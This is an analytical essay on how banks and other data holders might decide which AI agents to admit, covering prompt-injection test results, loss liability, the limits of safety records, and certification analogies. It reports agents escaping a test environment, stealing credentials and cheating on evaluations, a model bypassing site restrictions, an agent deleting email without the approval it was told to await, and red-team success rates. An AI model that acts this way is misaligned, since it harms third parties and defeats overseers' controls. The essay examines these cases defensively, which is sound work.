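If the woman's agent forwards her mail to a stranger, it also exposes what her sister and her doctor wrote. In the simulated shop, Wang and colleagues sorted the attacks by intended victim. Attacks on sellers, such as distorting a rating or cancelling an order, succeeded most often. Attacks on the user succeeded in about half of the runs, but the agent usually still completed her errand, so she would have had little reason to complain.

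Wang and colleagues also find that almost every successful attack harms the platform. This result partly reflects their decision to label every planted-text attack on a user or seller as involving some harm to the platform, such as an action outside its authorization rules. A shop may reasonably object to such actions, but the label doesn't measure how much they would harm it.

Real incidents have also affected outsiders, though the most serious began in tests. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. A later investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried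 out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that the agents stole credentials and used a previously unknown software flaw to cheat on their evaluation.

The incident shows how much damage agents can do to a company that has no part in their work. It is weaker evidence for selective access, because a list of approved agents would not have kept these ones out. No Hugging Face customer had sent them, and they did not request access.

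Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

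Anthropic's cases come partly from tests and partly from the company's own use of Claude, not from tasks Claude did for customers. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that agents also took unauthorized actions in 19 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test cases. These actions went outside the limits of the test and included attempts to deceive real people.

The same brief gives an example from ordinary use. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta asked her agent, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest emails to delete from her inbox and wait for her approval. It deleted emails without waiting. The failure was serious, but the loss was hers, and she had chosen the agent. TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's volunteers banned, is a better real-world example of a burden on outsiders, although they lost time rather than money.

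There is good evidence that agents can harm third parties, but less evidence that they commonly do so while doing tasks for customers. A bank could argue that it shouldn't have to wait for evidence that such harm is common when a model's developer has already seen the model bypass restrictions. That is a fair reason for precautions, but it better supports limiting what an agent can do than refusing every agent built on that developer's models.

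### Who pays when an agent errs

The law partly determines whether the user bears a loss. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers from their accounts. According to *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank must investigate the consumer's complaint, and the rule limits how much she can lose. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explain that this protection covers a payment made with login credentials that a thief stole in a data breach or obtained by fraud.

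A consumer who gives her credentials to an agent is in a weaker position. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law presumes she authorized the agent's transfers, even those that go beyond what she intended. She is generally responsible for them unless she has told the bank she withdrew permission or the bank has breached its own security procedures. On this reading, she would probably bear the loss if planted text made her agent send the electricity money to a thief. She could argue that the thief, not her agent, really started the transfer, but a court would have to apply the rule to a case its drafters did not have in mind.

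Lande (2026) disagrees with Goodwin, writing in *New Reg E Liability* that purchases by agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rule. If Goodwin is right, a bank can't justify refusing an agent by saying that it must repay whatever a bad agent loses, though it would still have to investigate complaints and might refund some customers to keep their business. If Lande is right, the bank has a direct financial stake in which agents its customers use.

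Shops have a stronger claim that other people's agents cost them money. Under the separate rules for credit cards, a consumer can dispute a purchase she did not accept or the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin points out that the card issuer must credit her account if a reasonable investigation supports her, and that in practice the shop bears the loss. A customer who merely dislikes what her agent bought has an incentive to claim that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Too many such disputes can lead a payment processor to penalize the shop or drop it.

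The user may also have a claim against the agent provider, but Goodwin considers that area unsettled. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's stated conditions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She can still argue that she never authorized a useless ticket. The outcome would depend on what she told the agent, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist. A user who runs her own agent has no provider to bring this claim against.

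According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Warner introduced in July 2026, does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an approved agent acts without authority. A bank that had to admit an agent under such a law would not know in advance who would pay for the agent's mistakes. That uncertainty is a reason to require insurance or a promise of repayment as a condition of access, though it doesn't show that any particular agent is dangerous.

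### Telling safer agents from riskier ones

The figures that developers publish are hard to compare, which makes it difficult for a bank to choose agents by them. VentureBeat compared three companies' disclosures on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic had published attack success rates for each kind of task, OpenAI only benchmark scores, and Google only improvements over earlier models. When VentureBeat compared newer models and added Meta, the companies still differed in the tests they used and the documents they published. A bank that admitted only agents with published attack rates might reward openness more than safety.

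The same models can rank differently on similar tests. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found almost no successful attacks on models from Google, Amazon and OpenAI, while models from xAI were the most vulnerable. But in the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, a Google model came last. A single model's score can also vary widely. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts in that contest, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for a single very strong attack and 63 percent when the attacker had a hundred tries.

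Which of two models is safer can depend on the attacker's skill. In a coding test reported in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, an automated attacker got 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Without protections specific to prompt injection, 9.3 percent of the tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.7 percent against Opus 5, so Opus 5 looked safer. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 57 percent of its tries against Fable 5.1 and 91 percent against Opus 5. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically well prepared because it had practiced on the same scenarios used in the test. Still, a bank that chose Opus 5 because of the first result would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

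The same model can also be dangerous in one product and fairly safe in another. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.08 percent of the time with them. One safeguard looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A bank that knows only that an agent runs on Opus 4.8 can't tell which rate is closer to that agent's own.

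A data holder may not even know which model is answering. When a filter for hacking or biology content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8 after such a switch, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of harm, but it made the product easier to hijack. A bank that approved Fable 5.1 by name would also have let in Opus 4.8.

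*BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out another problem with comparing agents. Some agents read a page's code and others look at an image of it, and converting a page from one form to the other can remove or change the planted text. An agent may then pass a test because it never encountered the attack.

A data holder can avoid some of these problems by testing the complete product on the functions it offers, with the same safeguards that customers will have. This would identify an agent that obeys nearly every planted instruction. It would be much less useful for ranking two good agents, because a difference of a few failures in a small test proves little. The holder would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or its filters, and when an agent connects through a browser, the holder may not know which agent it is.

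### What refusal saves and what it costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's customers use two agents for a million sessions each, and that each agent encounters planted text in one session in a thousand. The stronger agent fails in 1 percent of those 1,000 sessions and the weaker one in 20 percent. Each failure costs $500 on average, with $450 in stolen money and $50 in harm from exposed data. The stronger agent's 10 failures therefore cost $5,000, and the weaker agent's 200 failures cost $100,000.

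If the bank refuses the weaker agent and all of its users switch to the stronger one, losses from their sessions fall by $95,000. But some users might go back to working by hand. If an agent saves its user 50 cents' worth of time per session, refusal could make users lose up to $500,000 worth of time to prevent $100,000 in losses.

The bank could instead let the weaker agent read accounts but not make payments. This would eliminate the losses from stolen money, leaving $10,000 in harm from exposed data. Suppose reading provides 30 of the 50 cents of benefit. Or the bank could allow payments but ask the customer to confirm each one in the bank's app. If she catches four out of five bad payments, the remaining losses are $28,000, and confirming might take 5 cents' worth of her time per session.

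| Decision about the weaker agent | Value to users | Expected losses | Value minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit it fully | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Refuse it, and users do the work by hand | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse it, and users switch to the stronger agent | $500,000 | $5,000 | $495,000 |
| Admit it to read only | $300,000 | $10,000 | $290,000 |
| Admit it, but customers confirm payments | $450,000 | $28,000 | $422,000 |

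Refusal is the best choice here if users have a good substitute and the worst if they don't. Requiring confirmation does better than full admission, and its result doesn't depend on what users do next. The ranking changes when more money is at stake. If each failure costs $5,000 in the same proportions, full admission produces a net loss of $500,000, while read-only access produces a net gain of $200,000 and confirmation a net gain of $170,000. A brokerage with large accounts might therefore forbid payments by agents where an ordinary bank would ask for confirmation.

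The table also adds gains and losses that fall on different people. Someone who thinks that a user's saved minutes can't make up for exposing her sister's messages will give the losses more weight and favor stricter limits. The value of confirmation also depends on what the customer sees. If the agent writes the payment description, planted text can affect it too, so the bank itself should show the recipient and the amount. People also stop reading requests that appear too often. Goodwin suggests asking for confirmation when the merchant, the amount or the method of payment is unusual, and notes that asking for consent to the terms of every purchase would make agents less attractive.

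The least certain number is the share of sessions in which an agent encounters planted text. If it were one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the weaker agent would cause only $1,000 in losses, and a bank could hardly justify refusing it for this reason. Laboratory tests don't provide this number, because they place the attack where the agent will find it. *BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 pairs of test pages built around injections observed on the web, which shows that the threat is real but not how often an agent encounters an injection on an ordinary errand. The share is probably much higher for an agent that reads email, which anyone can send, than for one that sees only a bank's own pages.

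Refusing some agents could also change what attackers do. If a bank admits only two agents, its customers will all use one or the other, so a single attack that works on one of them can reach many accounts. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in their contest, also worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Admitting many agents would therefore not protect a bank from the best attacks. But it might limit the damage from attacks that exploit a weakness in one product, and the bank loses some of that protection when it admits fewer agents.

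### Users who go around a refusal

When a bank refuses a customer's agent, the customer might not switch to an approved one or go back to paying by hand. Some customers may give the refused agent their passwords, or choose one that passes for a person in a browser. Either way, the agent reaches the account through a browser, where the bank has the least control over it.

Suppose, in the invented example, that each refused user either switches to the stronger agent or gives the weaker one her password, and that a failure with a password costs $1,500 instead of $500 because no special cap on payments applies. If more than about 8 percent of refused users share their passwords, the bank would have done better to admit the weaker agent and ask for confirmation. If just under a third do, total losses are as high as if the bank had admitted the weaker agent fully.

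Some evidence suggests that such behavior already occurs. The login attempts Schwab detected show that some clients, or their agents, try the browser route at a firm that does not want them to, and Perplexity reportedly sent its agents back to Amazon after agreeing to keep them out. Agents may also get around a barrier without being asked, as Claude did when it reached data that required a token or a fee. When Anthropic monitored Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal, though in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked.

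None of these cases shows what share of refused users would do the same. Schwab's count could be low because few clients bother or because the firm detects few of the agents that get in. A bank can make the workaround harder by sending a code to the customer's phone, but a customer who wants her agent to get in can pass the code along.

Customers who share their passwords generally bear the resulting losses, which should discourage sharing. But many customers probably don't know this, and those who find out after a theft are worse off than if the bank had given the agent access with a payment limit. Forbidding customers to use their bank credentials with agents, as the law firm advises banks they may do, protects the bank's money more clearly than the customer's.

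How many people get around a refusal probably depends on what agents are still allowed to do. At the large banks that let agents read balances but not move money, a customer who only wants a summary of her spending has no reason to share her password with an agent, but a customer who wants an agent to pay her electricity bill still has one.

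## What a safety record can show, and who should judge it

A bank that lets some agents pay bills and refuses others has to work out which agents are safer. It can check each agent's safety record, but much of the evidence there describes something other than that agent, and the companies that produce the evidence often gain or lose depending on the result.

### What the record describes

Suppose the provider of the woman's bill-paying agent sends her bank a report showing that the agent's AI model resisted nearly every attack in a test. The model is only one part of the agent. The agent's software determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers between sessions, and whether anything checks a payment before it goes out. The settings determine whether she must approve that payment, and the bank determines which functions the agent can reach. Two agents with the same model can therefore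 differ greatly in safety, as the browser tests of Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards showed.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents about 30 widely used agents. One, HubSpot's Breeze, lets a business build agents that work on its records. These agents ask for approval by default, but the business can change that setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. A good record from businesses that kept the approval step would be little evidence that the agents are safe at a business that removed it. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its product, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model, so neither can vouch alone for the finished agent.

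Most published safety evidence is about models rather than agents. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only 4 of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documents about the model alone risk "false assurance".

Evidence about models is still useful. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one careful test of a model is relevant to many agents. A bank can use such a test to rule out agents built on a weak model, but it can't assume that an agent built on a strong one is safe.

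A bank can also examine the provider's record, including how quickly the company repaired earlier faults, whether it warned the businesses affected, and whether it kept the promises it made afterward. This evidence stays relevant longer than most test results because a company's habits usually change more slowly than its software. However, it doesn't show how often the current version fails.

### When an update makes the evidence stale

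Suppose an agent completes 15,000 sessions at the bank without a known failure, and its provider then replaces the model with a newer one. The new version has completed no sessions. The bank can give the old sessions some weight if it thinks the two versions are very similar, but that similarity is a guess until someone tests it. Newer models are not always harder to hijack, as the first coding test of Fable 5.1 and the older Opus 5 showed.

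Adding a tool or relaxing a filter can have the same effect, as can the bank adding a payment command that the agent has never used. A provider that rents its model from another company also depends on that company's updates. Since so many agents share a few model families, a single update could make the evidence about dozens of them out of date at once.

A bank could record which version of an agent each piece of evidence applies to, and ask the provider to repeat a fixed set of tests after any significant change. Until the results arrive, the bank might let the new version read accounts but not make payments. This would be better than freezing every agent at its tested version, because updates also repair known weaknesses.

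AIUC-1, a private certification scheme, requires internal testing before deployment for system changes "requiring formal review or approval", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The effect of this rule depends largely on who decides that a change needs review. A provider in a hurry may classify a new model as routine maintenance and deploy it without the testing.

### What each source of evidence leaves out

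A bank can draw on several sources, each with different gaps. The table below includes red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures in real use, and how the provider responded | Failures that nobody noticed, and the number of sessions that went well |
| Red-team tests | Weaknesses that a determined attacker can exploit | How often attacks occur in ordinary use, and attacks the testers didn't think of |
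| System cards | The developer's own tests and the faults it knows about | Anything the developer didn't test or chose not to publish |
| Audits | Whether the provider has the controls it describes and follows them | Whether those controls stop a new attack, and anything outside the agreed scope |
| Surveys of public documents | What different providers disclose, side by side | How the agents actually behave |

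At the end of 2025, a bank could learn little about the safety of AI agents from public documents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents in their survey and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. HubSpot reported that an outside company had tried to break into Breeze, but gave neither the method nor the results.

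A developer may have run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The researchers ran no tests of their own, so a bank can use their survey to see which providers have disclosed information, but not which agents are safer. Unlike the researchers, a bank can require a developer to show it unpublished results before granting access.

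The number of incident reports about an agent is not a reliable measure of how often it fails. Drug regulators have long faced the same problem, because doctors and patients report only some of the side effects they see. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Five reports about an agent could mean that it failed five times in ten million sessions, or that it failed thousands of times and customers noticed only five.

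A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey about burglaries. If 99 percent of residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare, but if only 10 percent answer, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. Agents are closer to the second case, since a hijacked agent may still finish its task and leave the customer with nothing to report.

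### What a clean record proves

Even a complete record with no failures can only put a rough upper limit on an agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent has completed n sessions without a failure, every session has the same chance p of failing, and no session affects another. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, we can set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p. This gives about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. An agent with a higher failure rate than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run.

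After 3,000 clean sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand sessions. If customers then use the agent for a million sessions, the record is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures. At $500 each, as in the earlier example, they would cost $500,000. The agent may fail far less often, but 3,000 sessions are too few to show it.

In the earlier example, the stronger agent failed 10 times in a million sessions and the weaker one failed 200 times. At those rates, the stronger agent has a 97 percent chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without a failure, and the weaker one has a 55 percent chance. A bank that saw 3,000 clean sessions would learn very little about which agent it had. It would need 15,000 clean sessions to rule out the weaker agent's failure rate with 95 percent confidence, and 300,000 to establish that an agent was as good as the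 stronger one.

A safety record shows less about prompt injection, because most sessions don't test an agent's resistance to it. In the example, only one session in a thousand contained planted text, so 3,000 sessions would include about three attacks. An agent that falls for 63 percent of attacks would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all three with a clean record.

Attackers also break the assumption that sessions are independent. The formula treats failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate, but an attacker can try different emails until one works and then send that one to every customer who uses the agent. The failure rate might be close to zero for months and then very high for an afternoon. Attackers also have more reason to study an agent once it has many users and permission to move money, which is when a bank would be relying on its record of few failures.

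A long clean record is better evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as paying the wrong bill, than about attacks. Even for ordinary mistakes, 3,000 payments of the same bill by one customer are weaker evidence than 3,000 varied payments. To judge how well an agent resists attacks, a bank needs tests in which skilled people get many attempts and can change their methods as they learn. It also needs payment limits, which reduce the damage from failures even if the bank has misjudged how often they happen.

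### Why openness can look like failure

A provider may report no failures because it didn't look for any. When a treatment seems to have caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A bank could ask an agent provider the same questions.

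Suppose one provider reviews 300,000 sessions, finds one hijacking and publishes it. Another reviews 3,000 sessions and finds none. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the first provider's upper limit is roughly one failure in 63,000 sessions, while the second's is one in 1,000. The first has much better evidence of safety, but a bank that only counts incidents would choose the second.

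This disclosure penalty can affect real products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of safety information. It was also one of eight agents they listed as having known incidents or reported security concerns. Moonshot AI's agent had only one kind of information and was not on that list. Manus disclosed equally little but was listed, so disclosing little doesn't always keep an agent off the list. Outside researchers can find faults too, though they probably spend more time on famous products.

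If banks refuse the providers that publish their failures, other providers will learn to investigate less. Anthropic's account of Claude getting around website restrictions gave data holders a new reason to worry about Claude, but no comparable information about companies that had not run such a review or had kept the results private.

A bank could reduce the penalty for disclosing failures by asking every provider for the same information, including how many sessions it reviewed and how it reviewed them. The bank could treat a refusal to answer as a reason for tighter limits. It shouldn't forgive every disclosed failure, because attackers can still exploit a weakness after a provider discloses it. Instead, the bank should restrict the affected function until the provider repairs it, and then judge the repair.

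### Agents with no record

New providers have the opposite problem, because their records are too short to judge. They may also be missing from surveys. The index included an agent only if it had attracted substantial public interest, its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belonged to one of several prominent industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller agents may behave differently. A bank that admitted only agents with long records would protect established companies from newer competitors.

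Building a safety record is even harder for people who run their own agents. A person who uses her agent once a day would need 41 years to complete 15,000 sessions. She can also change its model or settings at any time, which would restart the count. Her best hope is to share a record with other people who run the same software with the same settings. A bank could recognize that configuration if it could check that her agent used it.

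Trial access lets a new agent build a record while it can do little damage. Suppose a bank allows an agent 1,000 sessions, with one payment of up to $20 in each. Even if every payment goes to a thief, customers lose at most $20,000. The agent's provider could deposit a bond of that amount with the bank to repay them, so nobody would have to estimate the agent's failure rate first.

If all 1,000 sessions go well, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. The bank might then allow 10,000 sessions with payments of up to $200. At that rate, 30 payments would go wrong and cost up to $6,000, which the original bond would still cover. But attackers or a dishonest provider might wait until the payment and session limits were higher, so the bank would have to raise them slowly and keep the power to suspend the agent.

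A bond also can't undo the exposure of private messages, so a trial of an agent that reads mail should begin with only a few folders or senders. Bonds favor providers with money to spare, too. A student who runs her own agent couldn't deposit $20,000, but a bank could limit her agent's trial to ten payments of up to $20 each, so it could lose no more than $200.

Insurance spreads the cost by replacing the deposit with a premium. Fortune (2025) describes the case for it made by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind AIUC-1. Its cofounder Kvist argues that government rules are hard to get right and that AI companies are already retreating from their voluntary commitments. An insurer that pays for failures has a financial reason to demand better practices. He expects agent insurance to become as common as cyberattack insurance, in a market he puts at $500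 billion, though he has a financial interest in that prediction.

The incentive works only for losses that the policy covers and someone claims. An insurer may care about a stolen payment but much less about the woman's sister, who will probably never know that an agent exposed her messages. Insurance for new agents is also hard to price, because the insurer has no more history to go on than the bank does. It must either charge more to cover its uncertainty or rely on tests.

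### Whose incentives fit the job

The user knows best what an agent's help is worth to her, and she has good reason to protect her own money. But she can't run a red-team test, and she doesn't bear the harm to other people whose messages are in her account. Her choice should count most when the agent can affect only her.

A data holder, such as a bank, can watch how agents use its own functions, and it may have to pay when they fail. It probably errs toward refusing agents, because a theft by an approved agent causes complaints and perhaps headlines, whereas few people notice the hours customers lose when the bank refuses a safe agent. A bank with its own assistant also benefits from refusing competitors.

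A regulator earns nothing from approving or refusing an agent, and it can demand documents that a provider would never publish. But agents can change before a regulator finishes a formal review. Officials are also likely to be blamed more for approving an agent that fails than for refusing a useful one. They may be better at setting the rules for judging agents and hearing appeals than at ranking agents.

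A certification body spares data holders from testing every agent themselves, but providers usually pay for the certificate, and a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Evidence about how judges behave under these pressures comes from two older web systems, one in which browser makers decide which companies to trust and one in which websites paid for a seal of approval.

### How browser makers remove certificate authorities

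When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, and its browser shows a full-page warning if a site's certificate comes from any other authority. A browser maker is like a data holder choosing among agents, because it grants access selectively and its users bear much of the risk.

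In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum pointed out questionable certificates from Symantec, then a large certificate authority. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) recounts that an investigation found Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight. Symantec had known about their security deficiencies for some time. After a long public debate, Chrome's developers decided to withdraw trust in stages, and they finished doing so in October 2018.

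Symantec called Google's early claim of 30,000 faulty certificates "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out when, it said, all major authorities had made such errors (The Hacker News, 2017). Outsiders could weigh this objection because much of the evidence was public. Other browser makers also took part in the removal, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the result of a consensus among them. That makes a private grudge less likely, though it doesn't rule out some unfairness in how Google first presented its case.

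Entrust lost Chrome's trust in 2024 after a less dramatic failure. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust had issued about 26,668 certificates without a required link to a policy document. It kept issuing them after learning of the error, and argued that the missing link did not affect security. The rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days, but by May 1 it had revoked only 55 percent. Mozilla also listed Entrust's late report as a separate incident.

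Mozilla (2024) considered the incidents relatively minor at first but said that Entrust's poor response had made them substantially worse. Mozilla asked Entrust for a detailed report and published it for comment. Commenters said that many of the promised steps were too vague to measure, and Entrust had made similar promises to improve in 2020. In June, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates in November, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Cloudflare notes that Mozilla set its own cutoff for December 1.

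Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) says that the errors came from misinterpreting the rules and that some had nothing to do with security. The company has a point, since a missing link to a policy document doesn't let anyone impersonate a bank. But the browser makers were judging how Entrust would behave when a more serious error required it to inconvenience its customers. A bank could reason the same way about an agent provider that knowingly keeps a faulty version running because withdrawing it would annoy users.

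Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives similar reasons for a later decision to stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. In a case on Mozilla's public bug tracker (2026), Chrome identified six certificates that broke a new rule, and the authority responsible, Firmaprofesional, found a seventh in its own review. When the rules require every company to investigate and report problems, being open about them is less of a disadvantage, because staying silent also breaks the rules.

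Anyone can take part in the discussion, but as DigiCert points out, the browser makers decide. DigiCert has benefited from these decisions, since it competes with Entrust and acquired Symantec's certificate business, but its description matches what happened in both cases.

Data holders couldn't copy this system exactly. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so an outsider can find errors without anyone's permission. An agent's failures happen inside private accounts, where only the customer, the provider and the holder can see them. Providers and holders would have to publish incident reports with personal details removed.

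The certificate process would also be too slow for an emergency. Symantec's final removal came 21 months after the first forum post about the company. Chrome avoided some disruption in Entrust's case by letting existing certificates keep working, but a bank can't leave a hijacked agent connected just to spare users inconvenience. The bank would have to suspend payments at once and hold the fuller, more public inquiry afterward.

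Chrome also lets businesses keep trusting a removed certificate authority on their own computers. A data holder could offer users a similar override, perhaps letting someone read her own account with an agent she runs herself, after a clear warning. Such an override is easier to defend for a bank balance than for a mailbox, which contains other people's messages.

### What happened to the TRUSTe seal

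TRUSTe certified websites that met its standards and let them display a privacy seal. Visitors could reasonably take the seal as a sign that a site was safe. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether the seal was a reliable sign of safety, using about half a million of the web's most popular sites. He compared TRUSTe's membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited sites, filled in forms with new email addresses, and installed the programs the sites offered to check them for spyware.

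In Edelman's data, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, or 5.4 percent, were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it. By Bayes' rule, a certificate should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites are. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so seeing it should have lowered a visitor's confidence.

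Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a lenient certificate attracts the businesses that most need to look respectable. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' own statements about their practices, and it charged up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. The proportion of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which later applicants could exploit.

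The comparison has weaknesses. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also checked for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as a flood of email after registration, so a site could follow those rules and still count as untrustworthy. Complicated commercial sites might also have had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, those with the TRUSTe seal still did worse.

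TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that its members were safer than other sites. A certifier can improve each applicant a little and still certify a group that is worse than average if the worst sites are the most likely to apply.

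A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better, with only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data (about 1 percent) untrustworthy, although so few cases leave the difference uncertain. Edelman reports that industry sources attributed the result to BBBOnLine's detailed evaluation of applicants. The evaluation also caused a backlog, and the program later closed to new applicants. Strict review may have made the certificate more useful, but too few sites wanted it.

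The price of a seal can exclude good applicants as well as careless ones. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* noted that questionable sites may be able to afford a seal when trustworthy ones cannot. Many self-run agents would face the same obstacle.

### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is an early attempt to certify agents themselves. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. They include defenses against prompt injection and unauthorized actions. An outside auditor reviews the provider's evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this as combining adversarial testing with a structured audit.

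Older certificates mostly examine a company's practices rather than its agents' behavior. ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems, and SOC 2, a common report on companies that handle other businesses' data, covers their general controls. According to Resilient Cyber, SOC 2 addresses whether a company's infrastructure keeps customers' data apart, while AIUC-1 also covers whether an agent might bring one customer's information into its work for another. A bank should care about both, since an agent can leak data that the servers stored correctly.

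AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that ElevenLabs put its voice agents through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk before obtaining insurance. That is an average of 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all 417, and the tests were independent, its failure rate on that kind of test could still be as high as about 0.7 percent. This figure doesn't directly measure how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, where attacks are less frequent, or against new attacks that the testers didn't include.

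AIUC-1 also has some of the features that damaged TRUSTe. Zeltser points out that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the provider decides which product, tools and data the certificate covers. The provider also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

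AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if they certified dangerous agents. TRUSTe had no such exposure, so the argument deserves some weight. But if AIUC keeps only a small share of the risk, or if most victims never make a claim, it could still earn more from a lenient standard than a strict one.

A bank that relies on AIUC-1 would therefore need to know more than whether an agent is certified. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says that AIUC updates the standard quarterly, so two agents certified in different quarters may have met different requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 "Trustmark" to their entries in its public registry. The mark is convenient, but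 a data holder that checked nothing else would be relying on it much as website visitors once relied on the TRUSTe seal.

The scheme also leaves out many of the agents that most need a way to establish trust. Another Cloud Security Alliance page describes it as most relevant to organizations that use AI agents at scale or are beginning to deploy them. It is not designed for someone who runs an open-source agent on her laptop. The agent's developers could seek a certificate for a standard configuration, but the certificate would no longer apply once she changed the tools or the model.

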